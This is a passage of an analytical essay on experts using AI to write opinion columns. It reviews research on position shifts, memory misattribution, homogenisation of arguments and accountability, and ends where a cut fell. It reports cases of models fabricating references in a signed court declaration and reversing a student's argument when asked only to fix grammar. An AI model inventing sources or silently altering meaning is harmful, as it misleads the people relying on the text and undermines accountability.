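About 10,000 other people then rated both kinds of paragraph without knowing a model was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted paragraphs made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident. The comparison excludes cases where writers preferred their own version, so it covers only text they were reasonably happy to put their name to.

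A shift of 4.5 points is small, and it isn't necessarily a mistake. It is measured against the writer's own paragraph, which may understate a strong opinion. Still, most writers said they didn't want AI to make their politics look more extreme, and then approved paragraphs that did.

Röttger and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Warning the writers.** In a new group of 669, some had to acknowledge a notice about what AI tends to do to a text, for example that it makes opinions seem more extreme. They edited no more than the others and liked the AI text just as much.
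- **Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position.** The shift towards extremity went from 7.4 to 6.2 points, which could be chance.
- **Generating several paragraphs and choosing the one that another model predicted would be closest to the writer's position.** This cut the shift to 3.4 points, but writers now preferred the AI text in 49 percent of cases instead of 59.

The last result suggests that people like the text partly because it overstates their case. Readers tend to see more confident text as more extreme, so toning down one also tones down the other. Readers also trusted AI-assisted writers more and found their paragraphs more persuasive, mainly where the model had changed the impression most.

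### When the model only corrects the grammar

An expert might avoid all this by writing the column herself and asking for light corrections. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested that in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. Each essay came with a human expert's feedback and the student's own revision. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same drafts under several instructions, including to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar.

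Abdulhai and colleagues compared the revisions by turning each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The models moved them further, and mostly in the same direction, even when they were told to make minimal edits or fix the grammar. When told to make minimal edits, the models still cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent.

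Embeddings also respond to tone and vocabulary, so a large change in a text's embedding doesn't prove that its meaning changed. Individual edits are better evidence. One student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It reversed the student's reason, deleted the "perhaps" and kept the conclusion, which no longer followed. An expert skimming for changes could easily miss this, because the text still compares benefits with drawbacks and still concludes that America isn't ready.

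These models are small and cheap. The best current models probably follow such an instruction more faithfully, but many free writing tools run on small ones.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five worked without AI, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. People who had it write much of the text were 69 percent more likely to take no side than those without AI. These heavy users said their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the results. Light users, who mostly asked for information or advice, wrote essays much like those written without AI.

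The 69 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it, and those with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

Models made these essays more neutral but Röttger's paragraphs more extreme. The most likely explanation is that Röttger's models always received some indication of the writer's position. A chatbot tends to cover both sides when it gets only a question, but argues for a position when it gets one. An expert may therefore sign a column that is more even-handed than she is if she types in only a topic, or more sweeping than she would have written if she types in her conclusion.

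### Whose idea was it?

An expert approves a column once but may have to explain it months later. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people remember what came from a model. Its 184 participants produced 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then a sentence about each, with a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini supplying half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, participants saw the sentences again and had to say where each idea and its wording had come from.

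| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 92% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 38% | 79% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64% | 80% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% | 89% |

When participants had written up a chatbot's idea in their own words, they correctly identified whose idea it was only 38 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They usually claimed the idea as their own. Participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

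Psychologists attribute such errors to how people work out where a memory came from. Memories don't reliably include their source, so people infer it from clues such as whether they recall making an effort. A participant who remembers the effort of writing the sentence could easily credit herself with the idea as well. People also tend to mistake fluency for a sign that they produced something themselves, and models write very fluently.

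The table shows that whenever a person and a chatbot had shared the work, participants remembered the source of the words much better than the source of the idea. People who say that a machine wrote the words but the ideas were their own may therefore be misremembering where the ideas came from.

Participants produced 40 ideas of a few words each in little more than an hour, and most had no stake in the subjects. An expert would surely be better than they were at remembering where the main argument of her column came from, but she might be no better at remembering the source of a lesser point, such as the third reason in a list.

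Some people sign a text they know isn't theirs. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) named this pattern, based on two studies with 30 and 96 participants. People didn't consider themselves the owners or authors of text that AI had generated for them, but they didn't publicly declare the AI as its author either. They felt more ownership when they had more influence on the text. Personalising the AI's text didn't change the effect, so a draft in the expert's voice may not feel any more like hers. An editor who asks "Is this your own work?" could therefore get a yes from somebody who knows it isn't, as well as from somebody who has forgotten.

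### Are experts harder to influence?

The participants in these writing experiments were mostly members of the public, writing about subjects they hadn't studied. An expert writing in her own field can check a claim against more knowledge and has more to lose if it is wrong. But a model's claim about her field will usually fit what she already knows, which makes it easier to accept. The experiments don't show which of these matters more.

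The closest evidence on experts comes from data analysis. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. Each used an AI agent to help analyse data about a fictional farm advice programme, then recommended whether to expand or end the programme. The analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible methods. For each choice, the agent was randomly assigned one method and made the best honest case for it.

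According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), specialists sided with an AI agent 86 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected if they had ignored it. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent argued against them than if it agreed. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Research experience and self-rated expertise did not reliably protect against the agent's influence.

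The agent also favoured a randomly chosen one of the two final recommendations, but with much less success. Its preference moved the specialists by 17 percentage points, which might be chance. But the coin tosses for the four methods alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more popular one. A columnist could likewise guard her conclusion but be much less careful about the reasons for it.

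The trial was small, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Following the agent wasn't a mistake, because both methods were defensible. It may even have been sensible, since IT之家 reports that 6 percent of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, against 55 percent of those done without AI. Requarth argues that the result carries over to writing because developing an argument also involves dozens of small judgment calls. That seems right, but a columnist often starts with a position she has defended for years, and that difference from choosing a statistical method could matter.

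Peer reviews provide observational evidence on experts using AI to write in their own field. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 9,000 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference that had one review the detector Pangram classed as human and one it classed as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave less weight to a paper's clarity and significance, and their scores were about one point higher on average. The reviewers submitted those scores as their own verdicts. Reviewers who have AI write their reviews may be more lenient anyway, so the model may not account for the whole difference.

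### When the model puts it better

A person's own draft can misrepresent them too. In 52 percent of the cases where Röttger's writers preferred the AI paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. They had already written a paragraph themselves, so they weren't just saving effort. A Brazilian epidemiologist might be able to explain in Portuguese exactly which patients a vaccine helps, but only manage "the vaccine works" when writing in English. If she talks for ten minutes in Portuguese and a model turns her explanation into an English column, the column could easily be closer to her view than anything she would have written in English. The same goes for a surgeon who has time to dictate but not to write.

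How much the expert supplies makes a difference. Röttger and colleagues measured how far the AI text moved readers' ratings, averaged over 20 qualities that include welcome ones such as clarity:

| What the model received | Average change, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A rating from 0 to 100 | 10.5 |
| Bullet points | 10.2 |
| A full paragraph, to "improve" | 6.0 |
| A full paragraph, to "rewrite" | 4.8 |

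Text written from a few bullet points was hardly closer to the writer's own than text written from a single number. Ten minutes of dictation contains far more, including reasons and exceptions, so it should work more like the full paragraph.

People can also be good at correcting a draft when they set out to change it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants revised AI-generated text to match their personal style and reported correcting facts in about 31 percent of documents. One participant replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call". They presumably caught such errors because they knew what had happened. An expert has the same advantage when she checks statements about her own cases and data, but not when she checks a general claim that sounds right.

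### A claim that comes back

Suppose Ruth Amsel, the invented hydrologist, dictates notes for a column arguing that her town should buy out the houses behind its levee. Her reasons are the soft soil and the cost of repairs. The model adds a third reason, that a higher levee would encourage people to build behind it, so the next flood would do more damage. Amsel has read about this happening elsewhere. She likes the sentence and approves the column.

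Four months later, a radio interviewer asks her about the levee. She says new construction behind it has always been her biggest worry. The interviewer asks how many houses have gone up there since the town last raised the levee, and she doesn't know. None have, because the council stopped issuing permits for that land years ago.

Amsel could approve the sentence as long as she didn't disagree with it. If she had written it herself, she would have had to ask whether it was true of this town, which her readers were relying on a hydrologist to do. She could have asked the same question when she reviewed the model's draft. If she had looked up the permits, she would have cut the sentence, and that decision would have been her own work. By the time of the interview, she can't even explain that a model suggested it, because she remembers it as something she has always thought.

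## Does expert writing become more alike?

The third reason the model gave Ruth Amsel, that a higher levee encourages people to build behind it, would fit a column about almost any levee. If hydrologists in thirty towns have a model write up their notes, many of them could end up signing columns that give the same reason. Someone who follows flood policy would see many experts raise the same worry and would reasonably take it more seriously, even though most of them had merely not objected when the model added it.

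Columns can become alike in their wording, their structure or their claims (both conclusions and the reasons for them). The term "homogenisation" covers all three, and studies often don't distinguish them. Ten experts may all write "underscore" and still have thought independently, but not if they all give the same reason because a model suggested it.

### How many experts is a hundred experts?

Suppose a hundred hydrologists each estimate how high the next major flood will reach. If their errors are unrelated, the overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel, and the average is much more accurate than a typical single estimate. But if they all rely on the same faulty rainfall data, their estimates will be wrong in the same direction, and averaging won't remove the error.

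Let $r$ be the correlation between two experts' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of $n$ estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of $n$ independent estimates, each with variance $\sigma^2$, has variance $\sigma^2/n$. A correlation of $r$ between every pair of estimates multiplies that variance by $1+(n-1)r$, which has the same effect as dividing the number of experts by that factor.

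| Correlation between errors | 5 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

At a correlation of 0.1, no number of experts is worth more than ten independent ones.

These values of $r$ are only illustrations. None of the research below measured $r$ for expert columns, with or without AI. Experts in a field read the same journals and often had the same teachers, so $r was surely above zero before 2022, and the question is how much models add. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) gives some reason to expect an increase. It summarises earlier work showing that when many people rely on the same model, their errors can become correlated.

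The formula also assumes that every pair of experts is equally correlated. If $k$ of them use a model and everyone else's errors are independent, the formula becomes $n^2/(n+k(k-1)r)$. With $r$ at 0.3, a hundred experts who include 3 model users are worth 98 independent ones. With 16 users they are worth 58, and with 50 users they are worth 12. In Semafor's count of guest columns, 3 percent were mostly AI-written and 16 percent contained some AI text. The loss on those pages is therefore probably modest, but it would grow quickly if heavy use became common.

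A model can also make each expert more accurate, as it seems to have done for the specialists in causal inference. Any such improvement helps someone who reads one column, but it helps someone who compares many columns only if it outweighs the correlation. At $r=0.3$, the model would have to cut the variance of each expert's error to less than half its original value for a group of five to be more accurate than before, and to about a thirtieth for a group of a hundred.

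### Measuring similarity

Most homogenisation studies use embeddings. Researchers treat each text's list of numbers as an arrow and take the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and usually much lower for unrelated texts. They then average over all pairs in a set of $n$ texts:

$$H=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(x_i,x_j)$$

Some studies report the average distance instead, which is 1 minus this figure.

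The score can miss the position an expert takes, which is the most important part of a column. A column for raising Amsel's levee and one against it could score as very similar because both would mention the river, the soil and the houses.

Measured similarity can also rise just because texts are longer. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) compared the first ten words of 20,000 Reddit comments, then the first 150 words of the same comments. Under one common type of embedding, average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968. Liu had earlier reported that conservatives on one forum began to write more alike after ChatGPT came out, but that rise was only 0.008, and it disappeared once Liu and Shu compared comments of similar length. Shared news can raise similarity too. It rose at the time of 30 major political events, chosen in advance,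 because everyone was discussing the same thing, and fell back within weeks.

Liu and Shu checked 31 studies for these weaknesses. They judged 6 of the 12 studies that compare time periods to be at risk, but only 4 of the other 19. Experiments that assign people at random to write with or without AI are therefore better evidence than charts of similarity before and after 2022.

### The first experiments

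In the best-known experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories for young readers. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing about the AI. "Usefulness" in the table means roughly how publishable the story was.

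| Compared with writing alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to other stories, as a share of the range among unaided stories | +10.7% | +8.9% |

The stories got better on average but became less varied as a collection. The least creative writers gained the most, and the most creative gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma because every writer has a reason to use the model, but readers end up with less variety to choose from. The result held up, though somewhat smaller, when Liu and Shu recalculated it with three other kinds of embedding.

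Stories are very different from expert columns, and argumentative essays are a little closer. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had 38 professional writers produce 300 short argumentative essays. They wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with GPT-3, and a third with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on people's ratings of its answers. In the essays written with either model, the model supplied about a third of the text.

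Padmakumar and He found that only InstructGPT made the essays more alike. They listed the key points of each essay and grouped similar ones. Distinct points made up 79 percent of the total when people wrote alone, 78 percent with GPT-3 and 74 percent with InstructGPT. The sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so nearly all the convergence came from what the model contributed.

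Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old. But tuning on people's ratings is still a standard part of making a chatbot, so the contrast between GPT-3 and InstructGPT remains a useful clue about the cause.

### Wording

The evidence for convergence is strongest for wording. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) looked for words that had suddenly become more common in biomedical abstracts. They quote a 2023 abstract that begins "By meticulously delving into the intricate web". *Who Accommodates Whom?* reports that some of these words, such as "delves", became up to 28 times as common as expected. By December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of this vocabulary in most biomedical papers.

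These counts show that many scientists have come to use a few hundred of the same words as a chatbot, and therefore as each other, but not that their papers vary less overall. Authors who all start writing "delves" could still differ in everything else.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish human-written texts, and calculated how much the texts differed in complexity before and after. The variance fell by 21 to 50 percent. The standard deviation, which is closer to how far apart texts feel to a reader, fell by about 11 to 29 percent.

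Sourati and colleagues also tracked large collections of Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts over time. The variance fell in all three after ChatGPT's release. In the abstracts it had been falling since 2018, but the decline became nearly three times as steep. In the news articles, the amount of AI text did not predict the fall, and the researchers suggest that editors and house standards may weaken the effect of models.

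A popular model affects writers at competing newspapers, in different professions and on both sides of an argument. House styles and public relations firms also make prose more alike, but a house style applies to only one publication, and a ghostwriter has a limited number of clients. Among those clients, the effect can be stronger than a chatbot's. The nuclear industry's ghostwriter gave professors in several states the same sentence, which is more homogenisation than any chatbot would normally produce.

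AI suggestions can also make writing by people from different countries more alike. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write about topics such as their favourite food and festival. About half saw short suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. A program correctly guessed the writer's country for 90.6 percent of essays written without suggestions and 83.5 percent of those written with them. For emails asking for time off, which mention no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83 to 60 percent.

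The change was larger for the Indian writers, and corrected grammar couldn't explain it. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, while an essay written with AI mentioned family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". An Indian economist who writes for foreign readers could lose local detail in the same way, and that detail is often why such a column is worth commissioning.

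Models may also be changing how people talk. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research that found people adopting model-like patterns in speech, and *Who Accommodates Whom?* describes some of this evidence as causal. If that is right, even experts who write every word themselves could gradually adopt the same vocabulary.

For expertise, though, shared wording is mostly harmless on its own. An immunologist who has a model smooth her clumsy English still supplies her own judgement. Of the rewrites by Sourati and colleagues, 87 percent scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to the original. This is limited evidence that polishing preserves the argument, because the scores come from embeddings, which can easily miss a reversed conclusion like the one Claude Haiku produced when asked to correct a student's grammar.

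Readers lose some clues about the author when a text is rewritten. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that programs were on average six percentage points less accurate at inferring authors' personal characteristics from rewritten texts than from the originals. Human readers presumably use some of the same clues, for example to tell that a columnist is young, religious or from somewhere else.

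### Structure

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) offer the closest look at expert debate in *Argument Collapse*. They collected 1,039 short essays from *Room for Debate*, a *New York Times* series in which several people answered the same question, and 448 longer ones from *Boston Review* forums. The *Times* series ended in 2018, so no chatbot helped with those essays. The researchers then had five models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax families, answer the same questions.

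The models' essays were more likely than people's to open with a thesis, move to supporting points and end with a proposal. In the *Times* debates, the models followed a paragraph of support with a proposal 29 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for people, who more often added further support. People also used more explanation and storytelling, and 72 percent of their paragraphs were plain argument. When Kim and colleagues told the models about a particular writer's main argument, background and tone, 89 percent of the models' paragraphs were still plain argument.

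A standard structure does little harm to independence, and op-ed editors have long asked for something similar. But readers could lose some evidence if the model drops extra support to make room for a proposal. An expert can also have good reason to describe a problem without proposing anything, such as when the data aren't in yet.

### Claims

Kim and colleagues had another model extract the main argument of each essay and judge whether it substantially overlapped with any other in the same debate. Two human judges agreed with the model on 93 percent of the pairs they checked. In each debate, Kim and colleagues picked one representative argument from each model and compared the five.

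| Share of arguments that no one else in the group made | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting points among essays with the same main argument, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models generated arguments that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop aiming for sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued much the same. Others wrote about hand washing, advertising, religious ritual or the futility of trying to control suburban life.

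The human figures are probably higher than they would be for a random group of experts, because editors choose contributors to a debate partly for their disagreements, but the gap between 65 and 3 percent is much too large for that to explain. Kim and colleagues also found that the models' main arguments mostly overlapped with something a person had said, so the few answers the models kept repeating were sensible ones.

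The last row is the one relevant to Amsel because it shows whether writers who had already reached the same conclusion gave different reasons for it. People tended to use specific cases, such as what Hurricane Sandy revealed about flood protection, while the models more often used general principles and unnamed "research". Only 16 debates had enough essays with the same main argument for this comparison, so the exact percentages are less reliable than those for main arguments.

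Other studies also find less variety in AI output, though on less relevant tasks. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 with people's ideas in five datasets and found the models' ideas less diverse in every one. The difference ranged from small (0.38 standard deviations) to very large (5.5), which suggests that the task and the instructions matter a great deal. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports an extreme case in which only 6 percent of ChatGPT's ideas for a toy were unique, compared with 100 percent of people's. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research in which each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as a GPT-4 essay did.

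### Do different models think alike?

Expert writing may become more alike even when experts use different chatbots, because different models can give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to each model 50 times and reported detailed results for 25 models. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same developer wrote an identical slogan for a self-help page, starting "Empower Your Journey".

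Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures sound more alarming than they are. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the scores for answers to different requests, which are only about 0.1, though they say this is only a guide to the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as metaphors calling time a river and a thief. Such pairs score about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceed 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction.

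Nobody in this dispute has a good sample of human answers to compare with the models' answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but gave up because they suspected most participants had used a chatbot. In their test of 15 newer models, 81 percent of the metaphors about time involved a river, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so that figure alone doesn't show that models' answers are more alike than people's.

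The criticism seems right about the embedding scores, but it applies much less to *Argument Collapse*, which compared arguments directly and had human essays on the same questions. Together, the two studies suggest that switching from one company's model to another's will do little to make an expert's reasons independent.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Almost all of this research compares text written entirely by models with text written entirely by people. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) criticizes earlier research on student essays for this. An expert who gives a model her notes, cuts a paragraph from its draft and adds a case from her own work should produce text that falls somewhere in between.

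When an online petition site gave people in some countries an AI writing tool to use as they liked, the average similarity between petitions there rose by 0.056 from a base of 0.240, or 23 percent, according to *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025). Countries without the tool served as a control, which makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. But Liu and Shu name petitions among the settings where a change in length could distort the similarity score, so part of the rise may reflect length rather than what the petitions asked for.

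The evidence on whether scientists' claims become more alike is mixed. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues (2024) in which AI tools increased individual scientists' output and citations while the range of topics scientists studied shrank. That study covers papers back to 1980 and all kinds of machine learning, so it has little to do with ghostwriting.

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that authors who began writing with models were about 12 percent more likely to cite books, and that the works they cited were slightly newer and no more famous than before. If models were steering everyone to the same well-known sources, citations should have become more concentrated. These findings count against the simplest version of the worry that AI makes expert writing more alike, although reading more widely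 doesn't guarantee more varied conclusions.

No study has yet followed the columns of a group of named experts from before 2022 to test whether their claims converged. There is good evidence that expert commentary converges in wording, and its claims likely converge too where a model supplies the reasons, but the size of the effect on what newspapers print is unknown.

### Could personalisation restore the variety?

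Kim and colleagues tried to increase variety by telling each model to write a set of essays that differed as widely as possible. This raised the share of unique main arguments to between 45 percent for GPT and 82 percent for Gemini, which is higher than the human figure. But each model still covered only about half of the distinct arguments people had made. Together, the five models covered 98 percent of the arguments made by several people and 68 percent of those made by only one. Many of the additional arguments were ones no human contributor had raised.

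Readers most need experts for the arguments that only one person makes. An expert also wants just one column, so she has no reason to ask the AI for ten different ones.

Telling the model about the writer is closer to how ghostwriting works. When Kim and colleagues gave a model each person's main argument, background and tone, 18 percent of its supporting points were unique, compared with 9 percent without that information and 41 percent for people. So personalisation closes perhaps a quarter to a third of the gap in variety between the model and people. Schaeffer and colleagues also got a partial result by rewording requests for metaphors. The most common idea's share fell from 48 to about 35 percent, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly increase.

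The models in these tests lacked the writer's own reasons. An expert who dictates for ten minutes supplies those reasons, and the experiment by Padmakumar and He suggests that what people contribute themselves stays as varied as before.

Personalisation that copies only an expert's voice could make matters worse for readers. If thirty hydrologists publish the same reason in the same chatbot prose, an attentive reader may suspect a common source. A fine-tuned model that convincingly puts the reason in each hydrologist's own style removes that clue, so the reader will mistake it for thirty independent judgments.

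### Does good prose still signal good work?

Readers and editors have long treated careful writing as a sign of careful thought. Bietti and Bangerter (2026), in *Will the widespread use of large language models in scientific writing*, point out that such a signal is reliable only if it takes effort to produce. If anyone can produce a polished paper in minutes, polish no longer distinguishes those who did the work.

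Kusumegi and colleagues studied 2.1 million preprints (papers that authors post before peer review) from 2018 to mid-2024. They scored the complexity of each abstract by its sentence length and syllables per word, and checked whether papers posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of help from a language model, but with a lower chance among papers that showed signs of it. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine learning conference.

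Models may not have made any of those papers worse. Authors with weak results may use models more, and Kusumegi and colleagues say their data can't establish the cause. Either way, editors have a problem, because impressive prose in a model-assisted paper is now, if anything, a bad sign. But complexity isn't the same as good writing, and a clear explanation of a difficult point may still be informative.

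Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors to fall back on the author's reputation and institution. Opinion editors could do the same, and would then rely even more on the byline just as it becomes a poorer guide to who did the reasoning.

But models also have a large benefit. After scientists began using them, their output rose by 43 to 89 percent if they had Asian names and worked in Asia, depending on the preprint archive, and by 24 to 46 percent if they had Caucasian names and worked in English-speaking countries. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, examined 21 million abstracts and found that vocabulary became more complex in 2024 while sentence structure became simpler. The shift was greatest among authors working in non-English-speaking settings. The researchers conclude that models may bring more people into scientific publishing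 while making the results harder for the public to read.

Expert prose can become more uniform while the people publishing it become more varied, which could easily improve expert debate. A hydrologist in Dhaka who can now publish in English with a model's help brings data and experience that her American colleagues lack, so she probably shares fewer errors with them than they share with each other. Adding her to the debate can therefore improve it more than adding several more Americans. This advantage shrinks if the model also supplies her reasoning.

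### When models learn from their own columns

Suppose Amsel's column goes into the training data for a later model. The developer has little reason to exclude it, since it carries a hydrologist's name and comes from a respectable newspaper. The later model then associates hydrologists with concern about construction behind levees, and is slightly more likely to suggest the point to the next hydrologist. After a few rounds, a remark that began as a model's guess could look like the settled view of the profession.

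Researchers have worried about such a loop since at least 2023, when Padmakumar and He mentioned it. The best-supported part is the effect of training models repeatedly on their own output. *The convergence paradox* describes this as model collapse, in which the range of a model's output narrows. Kim and colleagues cite work showing that rare material disappears first, which would include an argument that only one expert makes.

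It is much less clear that this is happening with expert writing. Developers also train on a vast amount of human text, and they can filter out what a detector flags. Some AI text would get past the filter, but the loop needs more than a small amount to start. None of the studies here shows that columns ghostwritten by one model narrowed what a later model writes. The levee example is possible but speculative for now.

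Chatbots could keep converging on common arguments even if humans wrote every column in their training data. Kim and colleagues tested two reward models, programs trained on people's preferences that developers can use to score a chatbot's answers during training. In 67 to 75 percent of the debates they compared, the reward models scored human essays higher when someone else had also made the main argument than when it was unique. When a person and a model made the same main argument, both reward models scored the model's essay higher in every debate. Training a chatbot on such scores would push it towards familiar arguments.

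## Who answers when the text is wrong?

Readers expect an expert to answer for mistakes in her column, and the model that drafted it can't do this for her. An editor can't call it to check where a figure came from, a court can't fine it, and it has no licence or reputation to lose. Its developer is a poor substitute because it neither chose the topic nor decided to publish the column. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) therefore ties authorship to a human who can defend a work, respond to challenges, and revise or retract it, however many people and programs helped produce it.

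That rule is easy to apply when the expert wrote the text, but harder when she never noticed the false claim, or when an assistant ran the model and she saw only the result. Companies found a weakness in the rule long before chatbots existed, by writing scientific papers for academics to sign.

### The glyphosate review

In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review concluding that the weedkiller Roundup, whose active ingredient is glyphosate, posed no health risk to humans. Its listed authors were Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. In a February 2015 email quoted by California Insider, an employee of Monsanto, which made Roundup, suggested saving money on another paper by having the company write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way.

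The email became public in 2017, in a lawsuit by people who blamed Roundup for their cancer. The journal retracted the review in November 2025, 25 years after publishing it. By then other papers had cited it 614 times. Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's editors, told Retraction Watch that nobody had complained to him until two researchers asked for a retraction in July 2025. The investigation then took a month.

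None of the named authors answered for the paper in that investigation. Kroes and Munro had died, and Williams didn't reply. His college said in 2017 that it had found "no evidence" that he broke its policy against signing ghostwritten papers. The harm fell mainly on people who had relied on the review. According to the retraction notice, as Nestle (2026) summarises it, readers can't tell which parts Monsanto employees wrote or how far they influenced the conclusions. The US Environmental Protection Agency told The New Lede that its next assessment of glyphosate would not rely on the paper (*Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025).

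Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, maintains that the acknowledgments properly described Monsanto's involvement. *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) calls on the journal to reverse the retraction, and according to Undark (2026), more than 60 researchers support that demand. The retraction took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer, and a paper with hidden authors can still be right. But a review is largely a set of judgements about which studies deserve weight. The retracted review based its conclusions about cancer on Monsanto's unpublished studies, although others existed, and readers would have looked harder at that choice if they had known who made it.

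### A professor's invented references

Monsanto's employees at least knew what they had put in the paper. When a model drafts a text, it may contain a false claim that nobody knows is false.

Jeff Hancock, a communication professor at Stanford, studies technology and misinformation. In November 2024 he submitted an expert declaration for Minnesota's attorney general, who was defending a state law against deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) in elections. He charged $600 an hour and signed the declaration under penalty of perjury. It cited two articles that don't exist and listed the wrong authors for a third.

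The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT ‘hallucinations’ in court statement* (2024) explains how this happened. Hancock had written bullet points for a short paragraph, with "[cite]" wherever he still had to add a reference. He asked GPT-4o to turn the points into prose, and it replaced his reminders with made-up references. He usually checks the citations in his academic papers with reference software, but hadn't done so here.

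The opposing lawyers noticed the fake sources within four weeks. Hancock apologised and said he stood by all of his substantive points. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota accepted that the mistake was innocent and said she didn't fault him for using AI in research. But she wrote in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion* that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". She excluded his testimony and refused to consider a corrected version.

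His conclusions could all have been correct, but the court wanted his testimony because a judge isn't an expert on deepfakes. Once she knew that he had signed without looking up some of the references, she couldn't tell which other sentences he had checked. Newspaper readers also can't tell which sentences in an expert's article the expert has checked.

### Deloitte's footnotes

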